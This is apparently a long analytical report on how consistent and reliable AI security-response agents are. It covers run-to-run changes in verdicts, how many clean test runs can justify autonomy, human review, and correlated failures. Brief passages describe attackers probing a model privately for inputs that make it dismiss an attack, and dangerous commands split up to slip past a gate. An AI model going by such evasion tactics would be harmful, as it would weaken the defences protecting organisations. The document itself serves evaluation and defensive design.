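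To test for context sensitivity, Rabanser and colleagues had a model reword each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning. Separately, they changed the format of the agent's tools and data, for example by renaming fields. Most of the 15 models coped well with the new formats, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. The newest models were generally a little better at this.

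Their score for wording probably understates the problem, because it divides the average success rate on the reworded tasks by the rate on the original tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the average stays the same and the agent gets a perfect score.

Tsegai and colleagues found something similar in security work. Two of their five methods prompt the agent to check its decision before finalising it. Having the agent review its own answer corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. Having it write and answer a list of checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Many of these verdicts changed without new evidence, because the agents often just reinterpreted what they already had. However, a request to check is not quite an irrelevant change, since it asks for more work.

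### How small differences grow

An investigation involves many choices, and two runs can diverge at any of them. Noumi and colleagues give an upper limit on the probability that two runs match throughout. If a run contains L choices, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, that limit is κᴸ.

Suppose that at every step the hospital's agent takes its preferred option 99% of the time and one alternative otherwise. Two runs then agree at any one step with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98. They agree at all 30 steps with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, so almost half of all pairs of runs would differ somewhere.

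Noumi and colleagues conclude that developers gain far more by taking choices away from the model than by lowering the temperature, because the number of choices is the exponent in the chance of a full match. The arithmetic supports this less than they suggest, since cutting the steps from 30 to 15 raises that chance to 74%, and so does raising the agreement at each step from 98% to 99%. A better reason to remove choices is that ordinary code can make some of them, such as sorting files by type, the same way every time, whereas lowering the temperature still leaves the rounding differences.

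The formula describes the steps an agent takes, not its final verdict. Two runs can search the logs in different orders and both find the contractor's ticket, so runs agree on the verdict more often than on every step. But a single early difference can reverse the verdict.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case at a temperature of 0. A model had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites, and its first 93 tokens were identical on two runs. At the 94th, the model planned to "search for" the relevant part of the code on one run and to "check" the source code on the other. On the first run, it then searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. On the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

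Runs still diverged under greedy decoding (temperature 0), but later. For one model, two runs typically diverged at the 5th token at a temperature of 1 and at the 56th at a temperature of 0. Both points come very early in an agent's work, so the difference has plenty of time to grow.

### How often results change outside security

The case comes from the largest of these experiments. Bjarnason and colleagues made 12 agents by combining three models, two temperature settings and two surrounding programs. They ran each agent ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, all based on real problems in open-source software. This produced 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an agent's steps.

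The share of tasks that an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) did not reduce this variation. At that setting, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst run and 25.2% on its best.

One of the better agents solved between 61.8% and 65.0% of the tasks on each of its ten runs, but its results on individual tasks varied much more. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 76.2% of them at least once but only 49.1% every time. Success on roughly a quarter of the tasks therefore depended on the run.

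Rabanser and colleagues designed a measure for this kind of inconsistency. They gave each of their 15 models 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, and ran every task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeeded on a task, the outcome consistency of an agent is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five, because the score reflects repeatability, not quality. A task that succeeds on four of the five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. The scale is strict, but an agent that decided by coin toss would still average 0.2 with five runs per task.

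All 15 models had low outcome consistency, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the newest. Accuracy rose much faster than consistency over the roughly two years in which the models came out. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, just as the hospital's agent might check the change records before or after the network traffic.

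Screening papers for a literature review resembles alert triage more than either experiment does, because it also involves sorting a long queue into items to keep and items to discard. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records twice with the same instructions. It kept 493 records on the first run and 509 on the second. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, it kept 261 on the first run and 262 on the second.

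The two runs disagreed on 94 records. The first kept 39 that the second discarded, and the second kept 55 that the first discarded, so the differences mostly cancelled out in those totals. The runs disagreed on 29 of the 316 records that belonged in the review, so whether the review included those 29 depended on which run the researchers happened to use.

### How often results change in security work

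The most reassuring security result comes from SIABench, which tests agents on investigating recorded incidents such as ransomware attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) ran its 25 incidents three times each on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a temperature of 0. Scores varied fairly little in most categories, though GPT-4o's varied more on the harder incidents. The agents sometimes used different commands for similar questions, and one wrong command could lead to further errors and change the final result.

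This test has two weaknesses as evidence about current agents. First, both models are old, and Anthropic had deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet by October 2025. Second, Jajodia and colleagues compared average scores for whole categories of incident, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out, as they did in the literature review.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) looked at individual verdicts in *The History Is the Detector*. The team, at IBM, built a scanner that searches software for security flaws. Ordinary rules first pick out suspicious places in the code, and a language model then judges whether each place is really flawed. The team scanned one version of Pillow, a widely used image-handling library, ten times with GPT-5 mini.

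The rules picked out the same 8,115 places in all ten scans. The model reported between 125 and 147 flaws per scan, a fairly steady total, but the flaws it reported varied. Of the 243 different flaws it reported across the scans, only 56 appeared in all ten, and 55 appeared in just one. An average scan contained 55% of the 243. Almost all the differences arose because the model changed its verdict, not because a scan failed.

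The model gave the same verdict all ten times on 93.1% of the places, but most of those were harmless places that it dismissed every time. Of the flaws it reported at least once, it reported only 23% consistently. Most security alerts are harmless too, so an agent will probably show the same gap, repeating its verdict on nearly the whole queue but varying on the few alerts that might be attacks.

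Wu and colleagues had not confirmed that the reported flaws were real, so they also checked the scans against 21 vulnerabilities that became public after that version of Pillow was released. The rule-based stage missed 16 of them, and repeating the scan could not have found them. The other five reached the model. The ten scans together found four of those, but a typical scan found only one. The rules missed more vulnerabilities than the model did, but they missed the same ones every time, and the engineers could explain each miss. In eight cases, they had no rule for that kind of weakness.

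Switching from GPT-5 mini to the more powerful and much more expensive GPT-5.5 changed the list of reported flaws about as much as running GPT-5 mini again did. An average GPT-5 mini scan contained 78% of the flaws that GPT-5.5 reported, and two GPT-5 mini scans overlapped by 79%. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 only once, so its consistency is unknown.

The changed verdicts also came in groups. To save effort, the scanner sends the model several places from the same file in one request. When the verdict on one place changed, the verdicts on the others in that request tended to change too, while verdicts in separate requests varied independently. If an agent handles twenty related alerts in one session, it may well get all twenty wrong.

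Several other tests from 2026 found unstable verdicts:

- *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), from June, reports that no model gave consistent results when it searched the same website plug-ins for known flaws three times. Gemini came close, but some of the others were little better than a coin toss.
- *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), from July, describes a tool that searches the code of AI agents for endless loops. Its fixed rules found the same 340 suspicious places on three runs. The language model that filtered them kept 74, 73 and 70, of which 68, 64 and 60 were real faults.
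- Yang and colleagues, in November, ran their skill detectors three times. The F1 scores were mostly stable, yet two detectors changed their verdicts on 57.4% and 64.3% of the skills in one collection.

Cut-off scores may explain part of that last result. Tencent's detector starts each skill with 100 points and subtracts points for each problem it finds, and Yang and colleagues treat a skill as blocked if it ends with 60 or fewer. One problem rated "high" is enough to block a skill, but one rated "medium" is not, so the verdict can change if the model rates the same problem differently from one run to the next.

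The share of verdicts that changed ranges from about 7% in the Pillow scans to 64% for one skill detector. It depends on the model, the surrounding software and the number of borderline cases, so a hospital can't apply a figure from any of these studies to its own agents. Most of the studies also tested judgements about code or files. *SOCpilot* (2026), which deals with plans for responding to incidents, found the same overall pattern when it repeated its runs, but individual decisions can change while the overall pattern stays the same. For example, if a hospital group's agents isolate about ten servers every month, that number doesn't show whether they would isolate the same ten if they saw the alerts again.

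### What would remain without randomness

Suppose a vendor eliminated every source of run-to-run variation by using greedy decoding and batch-invariant arithmetic, keeping the model and hardware fixed, and giving the agent a stored copy of the logs. Each test would then need only one run, as a test of a rule does.

The vendor would still know the verdict for only one exact text. Ten log lines with the same timestamp can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, and each order is a separate input even though the facts are the same. Software could sort the lines before the model receives them, but it can't remove every such difference because some are evidence. For example, a script's file name may mean nothing or may reveal an attacker, so the agent needs to see it, even though the attacker can choose it.

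Combinatorial testing does not solve this, because it assumes that a failure depends on a combination of at most about six conditions. That limit came from counting failures in conventional programs, and a language model's verdict may depend on a combination of hundreds of words.

Removing randomness would also remove a useful warning. If an agent that uses sampling isolates the server on three runs out of five, the analyst learns that the case was close. Greedy decoding turns even a slight preference into the same answer every time. The agent could then always close the alert when the script is called "archive-old" and always isolate the server when an identical script is called "archive-new", and repeating either test would not reveal that the decision depends on the name.

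## How many test runs would show that an agent can act alone?

A vendor can run a deterministic rule once on each input and record a pass or a fail. With a response agent, one correct decision on an alert shows only that the agent can get that alert right. The vendor has to test many alerts and run at least some of them several times. Even then, it can certify only that harmful decisions are probably rarer than some rate.

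### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose that an agent takes a harmful action, such as isolating a healthy server, on a proportion p of alerts. The vendor tests it on n alerts drawn at random from those it will meet in use. Each test goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If no harmful action occurs, the vendor can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean result very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the highest rate that the vendor can't rule out is the solution of

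(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is roughly 3/n. For an organisation that handles 10,000 alerts a day, this gives:

| Harmful-action rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Harmful actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 a day |
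| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 1 every 100 days |

If one harmful action occurs during the test, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000.

Some operators let an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, so an operator can't yet tell a flawless agent from one that gets about a quarter of its actions wrong. The 25.9% is not the chance that the eleventh action fails, which would be 1 in 12 if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. Taneja and Weber both work for Pheo, which makes software that checks agents' actions.

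Missed attacks are harder to test for, because only alerts caused by attacks count as runs. If 1 alert in 1,000 is an attack, the organisation gets ten attacks a day. It would need about a month to collect the 299 attacks required to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 100, and about ten months to collect the 2,995 required to rule out 1 in 1,000. A vendor can add simulated attacks, but these tend to resemble one another. In the simulated network that Tsegai and colleagues used, two rules produced nearly all the attack alerts.

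### Many alerts or many reruns

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. A vendor with only ten well-understood alerts might run each one 100 times and report 1,000 clean runs, but these would be far weaker evidence than clean runs on 1,000 different alerts.

The reason is that test results vary in two ways. Between-case variance, σ_b², measures how much the probability of failure differs from one alert to another. Within-case variance, σ_w², measures how much the outcome changes when the agent runs the same alert again. If the vendor tests m alerts k times each, the variance of its estimated failure rate is

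σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (mk)

With ten alerts and 100 runs of each, this is σ_b²/10 + σ_w²/1,000. With 1,000 alerts and one run of each, it is σ_b²/1,000 + σ_w²/1,000. Reruns average out the agent's inconsistency, but they can't show how it would handle other alerts.

The share of the variance that lies between cases, ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²), determines how much the reruns are worth. In total, mk runs carry about as much information as

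mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 runs on ten alerts are worth about 20. Further reruns add almost nothing, because the figure can never exceed m/ρ, which is also 20. Twenty clean runs leave a failure rate of about 14% possible, whereas 1,000 different alerts would leave 0.3%.

A ρ of 0.5 is realistic. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured ρ in seven collections of agent runs and found values between 0.25 and 0.81 in six of them. One collection had 520 runs of command-line work but only 13 tasks, so it gave about as much information as 30 independent runs. Some of these runs came from different agents attempting the same task, and repeated runs of a single agent may be even more alike.

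A test can mislead if it wrongly treats runs as independent. Gan and colleagues applied a standard statistical guarantee that makes this assumption to a language model that judged whether agents had succeeded. Under the guarantee, the model could decide 98% of the cases in one collection, supposedly with at most a 5% risk that its error rate would exceed the agreed limit. When the team redrew the sample of tasks many times, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the draws.

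NIST's *New Report*, released in February 2026, draws a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running ten alerts 100 times each gives a precise estimate of accuracy on those ten alerts, but a poor estimate of accuracy on similar alerts in general. How much results vary between runs of the same question, relative to how much they vary between questions, also depends on the task. The models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. Compared with the logic problems, their results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem but more from one problem to the next.

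Running each alert two or three times is still worthwhile because it lets the vendor estimate both variances and identify the borderline alerts that analysts should examine.

### Getting it right every time

The measure pass^k shows whether an agent can be relied on to repeat a success, which an average success rate does not. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeded in c of m runs of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of its c successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all m runs.

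Suppose the hospital runs four alerts ten times each and wants to know pass^5:

| Alert | Correct runs out of 10 | Chance that 5 of those runs, picked at random, are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 100% |
| C | 9 | 126 / 252 = 50% |
| D | 5 | 1 / 252 = 0.4% |

The agent's average success rate is 85%, and its pass^5 is about 63%. If it had an 85% chance of success on every alert, pass^5 would be 0.85⁵, or 44%. The real figure is higher because the agent is dependable on alerts A and B, and most of its errors are on D.

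Real agents show the same pattern. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks in an average run and 15.5% in all five runs. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved only 0.5% in all five.

The right k depends on how often a case recurs. If the contractor's archiving job raises an alert every Sunday, the hospital needs 52 correct decisions in a year. An agent that is right 99% of the time has a 59% chance of getting all 52 right.

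Pass^k is a poor guide to rare, serious errors. Ten runs per alert will seldom expose a mistake that happens once in 10,000 runs, and pass^k counts a clumsy report and a wrongly isolated server equally as failures. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason: an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well on average. They instead make it a hard constraint that safety must not get worse.

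### The classic argument about the limits of testing

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software, where a typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long testing this would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system that just met the requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

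Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could do better by fixing each bug as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend suggested that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University London published a similar argument the same year. They concluded that nobody could demonstrate such extreme reliability before a system went into use, whether by testing, good engineering practice or a combination of evidence. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complain that other writers credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing somebody can pay for.

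Testing is more practical for a security agent than for a flight computer. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. Their flight computer handled ten inputs a second. For a system with the same reliability target that receives one input a day, they calculate that testing would take 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second.

An agent takes much longer than that to investigate each alert, but a vendor can run many copies at once. If an investigation takes two minutes, a single agent would need more than 11 years to complete the three million runs in the last row of the first table, while a thousand copies would finish in about four days.

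The harder part is finding three million different alerts and establishing the right answer to each. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 140 working years. Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same shift in difficulty in 2011. Faster computers had made very long tests practical, so the main doubt had become whether testers could trust the equipment that ran each test and judged the result.

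Testing alone can therefore support a claim that an agent acts harmfully on no more than 1 in 1,000 alerts, or 1 in 10,000 with a serious effort. Most organisations cannot run enough tests to support a claim of 1 in a million. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 can mean a harmful action every day because there are so many alerts.

### Prior evidence, narrower claims and staged operation

One reply to the argument is that testers usually know how engineers built the system and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian methods can combine this knowledge with test results.

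But the chance that a reliability claim is wrong can matter more than the claimed failure rate. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, and that the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 of an accident on each flight, almost all of it from the chance that the certificate is wrong.

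Strigini recommends a weaker "backup" claim that would hold even if the main one failed. For example, a hospital could let its agent isolate no more than one server an hour, which limits the damage however bad the agent's judgement is. Safe operation under close monitoring then gradually reduces the remaining doubt.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), however, shows that if a cautious assessor doubts whether the tests are independent, confidence first rises with each clean result, then peaks and can fall towards zero. This may be because a long run of successes could also mean that the tests keep repeating similar, easy cases.

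*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this reversal cannot happen if the software might be perfect. Its example is a reactor protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident that it contains no faults. A small rule file might also be simple enough, but nobody could credibly say this of a language model.

A vendor could also make a narrower claim, such as that the agent can safely isolate staff laptops at night, rather than that it is safe in general. If that situation arises 50 times a day, a harmful-action rate of 1 in 1,000 means one mistake every 20 days on average, and 2,995 tests without a harmful action are enough to support that rate.

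*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority in this way, one class of action at a time. Each permission needs its own evidence, though, and the agent will pass some tests by luck. Taneja and Weber give the example of an agent tested for 100 permissions, each at 95% confidence. If it were just bad enough to be refused all of them, it would still pass about five of the tests.

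Deploying an agent in stages builds evidence while limiting harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which a cautious first deployment keeps the risk low and its safe operation justifies the next, larger one. A security team can start even more safely in shadow mode, where the agent records what it would have done while analysts handle the alert.

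In the next stage, people usually approve the agent's proposals. Taneja and Weber point out that a clean record here shows how often harm occurs with a reviewer, while the operator needs to know how often it would occur without one. They know of no way to estimate the second rate from approval records alone.

Better records help to some extent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises teams to count the proposals that people changed or abandoned as well as those they approved. If an analyst corrects the server's name in every proposal and then approves it, the agent has a 100% approval rate even though it would isolate the wrong server every time if it acted alone.

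### What can undermine a large test

Even 30,000 clean runs are evidence only about the mix of alerts in the test, and an agent's operational profile can change. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action on 1 in 10,000 familiar alerts and on 1 in 50 alerts about newly installed software. If new software causes 1 alert in 1,000 during the test, the overall rate of harmful actions is about 1 in 8,300. If the hospital then replaces its patient-record system and new software causes 1 alert in 20, the same agent's overall rate rises to about 1 in 900.

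Attackers change the mix deliberately. A random sample might show that only one script name in a million leads the agent to dismiss a theft, but an attacker who finds that name will use it every time. The attacker may be able to search for it privately by running the same model on invented alerts. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their reliability measures.

Taneja and Weber tested their own rule-based gate, which classifies an agent's commands by how dangerous they are. They checked 50 commands that the gate had held in ordinary use and found that it had classified 49 correctly. But when they deliberately disguised dangerous commands, the gate missed all three cases in which they split "download this program and run it" into separate commands.

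Wrong labels cause a different problem. Vendors often test agents on past alerts and treat the analyst's original verdict as the right answer. If 0.5% of those verdicts are wrong, a test of 30,000 alerts contains 150 wrong labels, while an agent that errs once in 10,000 alerts would make three mistakes. Analysts can re-examine the alerts where the agent and the label disagree. But if the original analyst and the agent both dismissed an attack, they would have no reason to look at it again, and the test would count the agent's mistake as a success.

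Automatic grading still requires people. Gan and colleagues cite earlier work on agents that use live websites, in which rule-based checkers undercounted successes and language-model judges overcounted them.

### Testing again after a change

A vendor that replaces the model or edits the prompt has a new agent, and the old test results no longer apply directly. The vendor will want to know whether the change has made the agent worse.

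Detecting that a new version makes a rare error more often takes even more runs than the original test. Suppose the old version took a harmful action on exactly 1 in 1,000 alerts. In 9,000 runs it would average nine harmful actions, and a version twice as bad would average 18. The vendor could reject the new version if it takes 15 or more harmful actions. An equally good version would reach 15 by chance about 4% of the time. A version twice as bad would reach it about 79% of the time, so the vendor would miss the doubling about one time in five.

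The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the error rate, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 90,000 runs. These figures also assume that the vendor already knows the old version's error rate precisely. If it has to measure both versions, it needs about 19,000 runs of each for an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

Testing both versions on the same alerts saves analysts some labour, since they need to judge only the alerts on which the versions disagree, but it doesn't make rare errors appear more often.

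Common failures are easier to compare but still take many runs. For coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine runs of their 500-task test, and detecting an improvement of one point takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) estimates that an agent choosing a recovery step after a failure would need hundreds or thousands of trials of each step to prove which is best, if the steps' success rates differ by 5 to 10 points.

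Some of the old evidence may still count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that completes 200 scenarios without failure after moving to new conditions. Also counting 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises an assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%. The increase depends on the belief that the new conditions are probably no harder than the old ones. A security vendor would have to justify a similar belief about a new model or prompt, which is difficult when rewording alone can change an agent's decisions.

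### The thresholds people have set

Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation has an explicit target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Guidance for AI agents is much less developed. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international AI measurement network that includes nine countries and the European Union, covers automated tests of language models but not agents. It refers readers to other sources, including a draft from NIST. When NIST invited comments on that draft, Princeton University researchers submitted their findings on agent reliability in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

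Most of the available numbers come from researchers and practitioners. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests running each test task 10 to 50 times and requiring a pass rate of 80% on a task that should succeed 90% of the time, and 100% on a safety-critical task. Taneja and Weber instead let the operator choose a tolerable failure rate for each class of action, which determines how many clean runs are needed. They propose the groupings below, but their own product still applies one threshold to every class.

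| Requirement | Failure rate that a perfect result can't rule out |
|---|---|
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, safety-critical task: 10 of 10 runs | 25.9% |
| The same task: 50 of 50 runs | 5.8% |
| Taneja and Weber, writing documents and tests: 29 clean runs | 10% |
| Running ordinary commands: 59 clean runs | 5% |
| Changing business logic: 149 clean runs | 2% |

An agent that fails one time in 18 could still pass a test that requires it to succeed on all 50 runs. At 10,000 alerts a day, even the 2% limit would permit 200 failures.

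Another weakness of Taneja and Weber's scheme is that a rejection only resets the count to zero, so an unreliable agent can keep trying until it passes. The threshold is meant to keep out an agent that fails 5% of the time, but they calculate that such an agent will achieve 59 clean runs in a row after 392 approvals on average. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time would need only about 69.

Other researchers are more willing to leave a result undecided. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a testing tool with three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the data are compatible with a success rate of 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), a study of agents that build engineering simulations, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success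 rate as low as 29%.

*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes a series of gates for agents that interpret satellite images in disasters. To pass the first gate, an agent would need a stable pass^k and would have to decline questions that the images can't answer. The user sets the threshold for this gate. No agent has formally passed it, because no benchmark reports both measures. Later gates include shadow mode and supervised release.

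Some designers would not let an agent take the most serious actions alone, however many test runs it passed. Taneja and Weber never allow unattended action in 13 of their 33 classes, reasoning that a clean record can't make an irreversible action reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent for security operations centres that also leaves irreversible network changes to people, but can carry out reversible containment after internal checks.

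The two designs may differ on disabling an account. Taneja and Weber's forbidden classes include changes to access rights, which presumably include this, although an administrator can restore an account in minutes. Commercial agents such as Blackpoint's already act against compromised accounts on their own.

Keeping a person in charge of an action helps only if that person notices mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also suggests planting incorrect proposals and blocking them before they take effect. A hospital could plant a proposal to isolate the wrong server and record whether the analyst on duty objects. If analysts routinely approve such proposals, the agent is in practice already acting alone.

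## Do scattered errors do less harm than one shared failure?

A test on several thousand alerts can show roughly how often an agent acts harmfully, but it reveals little about whether the harmful actions happen at the same time. An agent that is wrong on 1 alert in 1,000 might isolate one healthy server at a time, in many hospitals over many months, or it might decide correctly for years and then isolate every server on the same night. The harm usually differs between these two cases, even when the error rate is the same.

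### The same average with a different spread

Suppose a vendor's product makes one decision on each of 100,000 machines every night, and each decision has a 0.001 probability of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 a night, whether or not the errors are connected, because averages add up.

The spread around the average depends on whether the errors are connected. If they are independent, their variance is np(1 − p), where n is the number of decisions and p is the probability of an error. Here the variance is 99.9, so the standard deviation is about 10, and almost every night will have between 70 and 130 errors.

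If the errors are all-or-nothing, as when a faulty rule affects every machine alike, 999 nights in 1,000 have no errors and the remaining night has 100,000. The average is still 100 errors a night, but the standard deviation is about 3,160.

Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If r is the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, the variance is

np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)

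The n − 1 is there because each decision can be wrong together with any of the others. When n is large, even a faint connection produces a wide spread:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of nightly errors | Chance that a decision is wrong if another one is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 33 | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 316 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 3,160 | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about three times the expected number of errors. It also means that most nights have fewer errors than the average. In a common statistical model, each night has its own error rate, which varies at random around 0.001. With a correlation of 0.01, about half of all nights would have no errors, while about one night in 40 would have more than 1,000. A vendor that judged its product by a week with few errors would therefore learn little about the bad nights.

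### Why scattered errors can do less harm

If every error costs the same, scattering the errors doesn't change the expected harm. At $500 for each wrongly isolated machine, customers would lose an average of $50,000 a night however correlated the errors were. Scattered errors do less expected harm only if the cost per machine rises with the number of machines down at once.

When repair capacity is limited, losses often grow faster than the number of failed machines. Suppose that N machines go down together and technicians can restore c of them a day. The last machine waits N/c days and the average machine about half as long, so the total loss is about N²/2c machine-days. If technicians can restore 100 machines a day, 100 errors in one night cause a loss of 50 machine-days, and 100,000 errors cause a loss of 50 million. If the larger failure happens one night in 1,000, it averages 100 errors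 a night, the same as the scattered errors, but its average loss is 50,000 machine-days a night, a thousand times theirs.

That calculation exaggerates the difference, because more technicians work on a larger failure. Each organisation that lost computers in the CrowdStrike crash had its own staff, and recovery took days rather than years. But within one hospital, the same few people had to deal with every broken machine at once.

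If losses did rise with the square of the number of machines, about 3,160 independent errors every night would do as much harm, on average, as a nightly 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 errors together. The rule would average 100 errors a night, so the agents could make about 32 times as many errors as the rule before they did more harm.

Scattered errors also leave most substitutes working. In the earlier example of the archiving job, agents wrongly isolated the file servers of 12 of the 200 hospitals, while the faulty rule isolated all 200. A hospital without its patient records can send ambulances to a neighbour if the neighbour still has its own. If the agents' errors fall at random, the neighbour will also have lost its server about 6% of the time, compared with every time under the faulty rule.

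### Why scattered errors can do more harm

The comparison so far has been between agents and a rule with the same average error rate, or with only a limited difference. In practice, agents may be wrong far more often than a well-tested rule. If each error does a fixed amount of harm, agents that are wrong ten times as often do ten times the harm, however widely their errors are scattered.

The harm from missed attacks also adds up differently from the harm from broken machines. Suppose an attacker tries the same method on 200 hospitals, and each hospital's agent has a 1% chance of missing it. On average, the attacker gets into two hospitals, whether the agents miss the attack independently or either all miss it or all catch it. But the chance that at least one hospital is breached is 87% if the misses are independent, compared with 1% if the agents all miss or all catch the attack. Independent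 misses are therefore worse if one breach is enough for the attacker, for example because the hospitals share a records system.

Within a single hospital, the effect can reverse. An intrusion often raises several alerts, and the attacker has to get past all of them. If an agent misses 40% of attack alerts and its misses are independent, it will miss five in a row about 1% of the time. If it misses all five for the same reason, it will do so 40% of the time. When failures are independent, it is less likely that every defence fails but more likely that at least one does.

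How long an error lasts matters as much as how many machines it affects. Suppose an error makes the security software ignore a dangerous program. If it has a 0.001 probability of affecting all 100,000 machines at once, and engineers would reverse it within two hours, the expected exposure is at most 200 machine-hours. If it instead affects 100 scattered machines and lasts two weeks on each, the exposure is 33,600 machine-hours.

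Two weeks is a realistic time for an intrusion to go undetected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident-response business, reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) links the increase to attackers who hide in edge devices, such as routers at the border of a network, because these usually lack standard monitoring data. The figures cover intrusions in general, not just those that an AI agent had dismissed, but they show how long a missed attack can persist.

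### Five agent designs on the same alerts

Scattered errors can only have these advantages if the errors really are scattered. The most direct test so far comes from ALERT-BENCH, the simulated company network that Tsegai and colleagues described in October 2026. They tried five agent designs on the same 1,247 alerts:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three tool calls, most of them searches, and gives a verdict.
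- ReAct makes up to five, choosing each one after it has read the previous result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification check their own verdicts, as described earlier.

None of the methods was good at catching the attack. Direct-Prompt, the simplest, did best but still missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Self-Consistency missed 54.2% and Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2%.

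Self-Consistency still performed poorly after voting across its three investigations, but this is weak evidence that the investigations shared their errors. A majority vote helps only when each voter is right more often than wrong, and the two designs not listed above, ReAct and Self-Refine, missed about half of the attack alerts.

All five designs missed the same 26 attack alerts and caught the same 32. If each design had missed attacks independently at its own rate, all five would have missed about 9 of the same alerts and caught about 4. The designs agreed far more often than they would by chance, both when they were wrong and when they were right.

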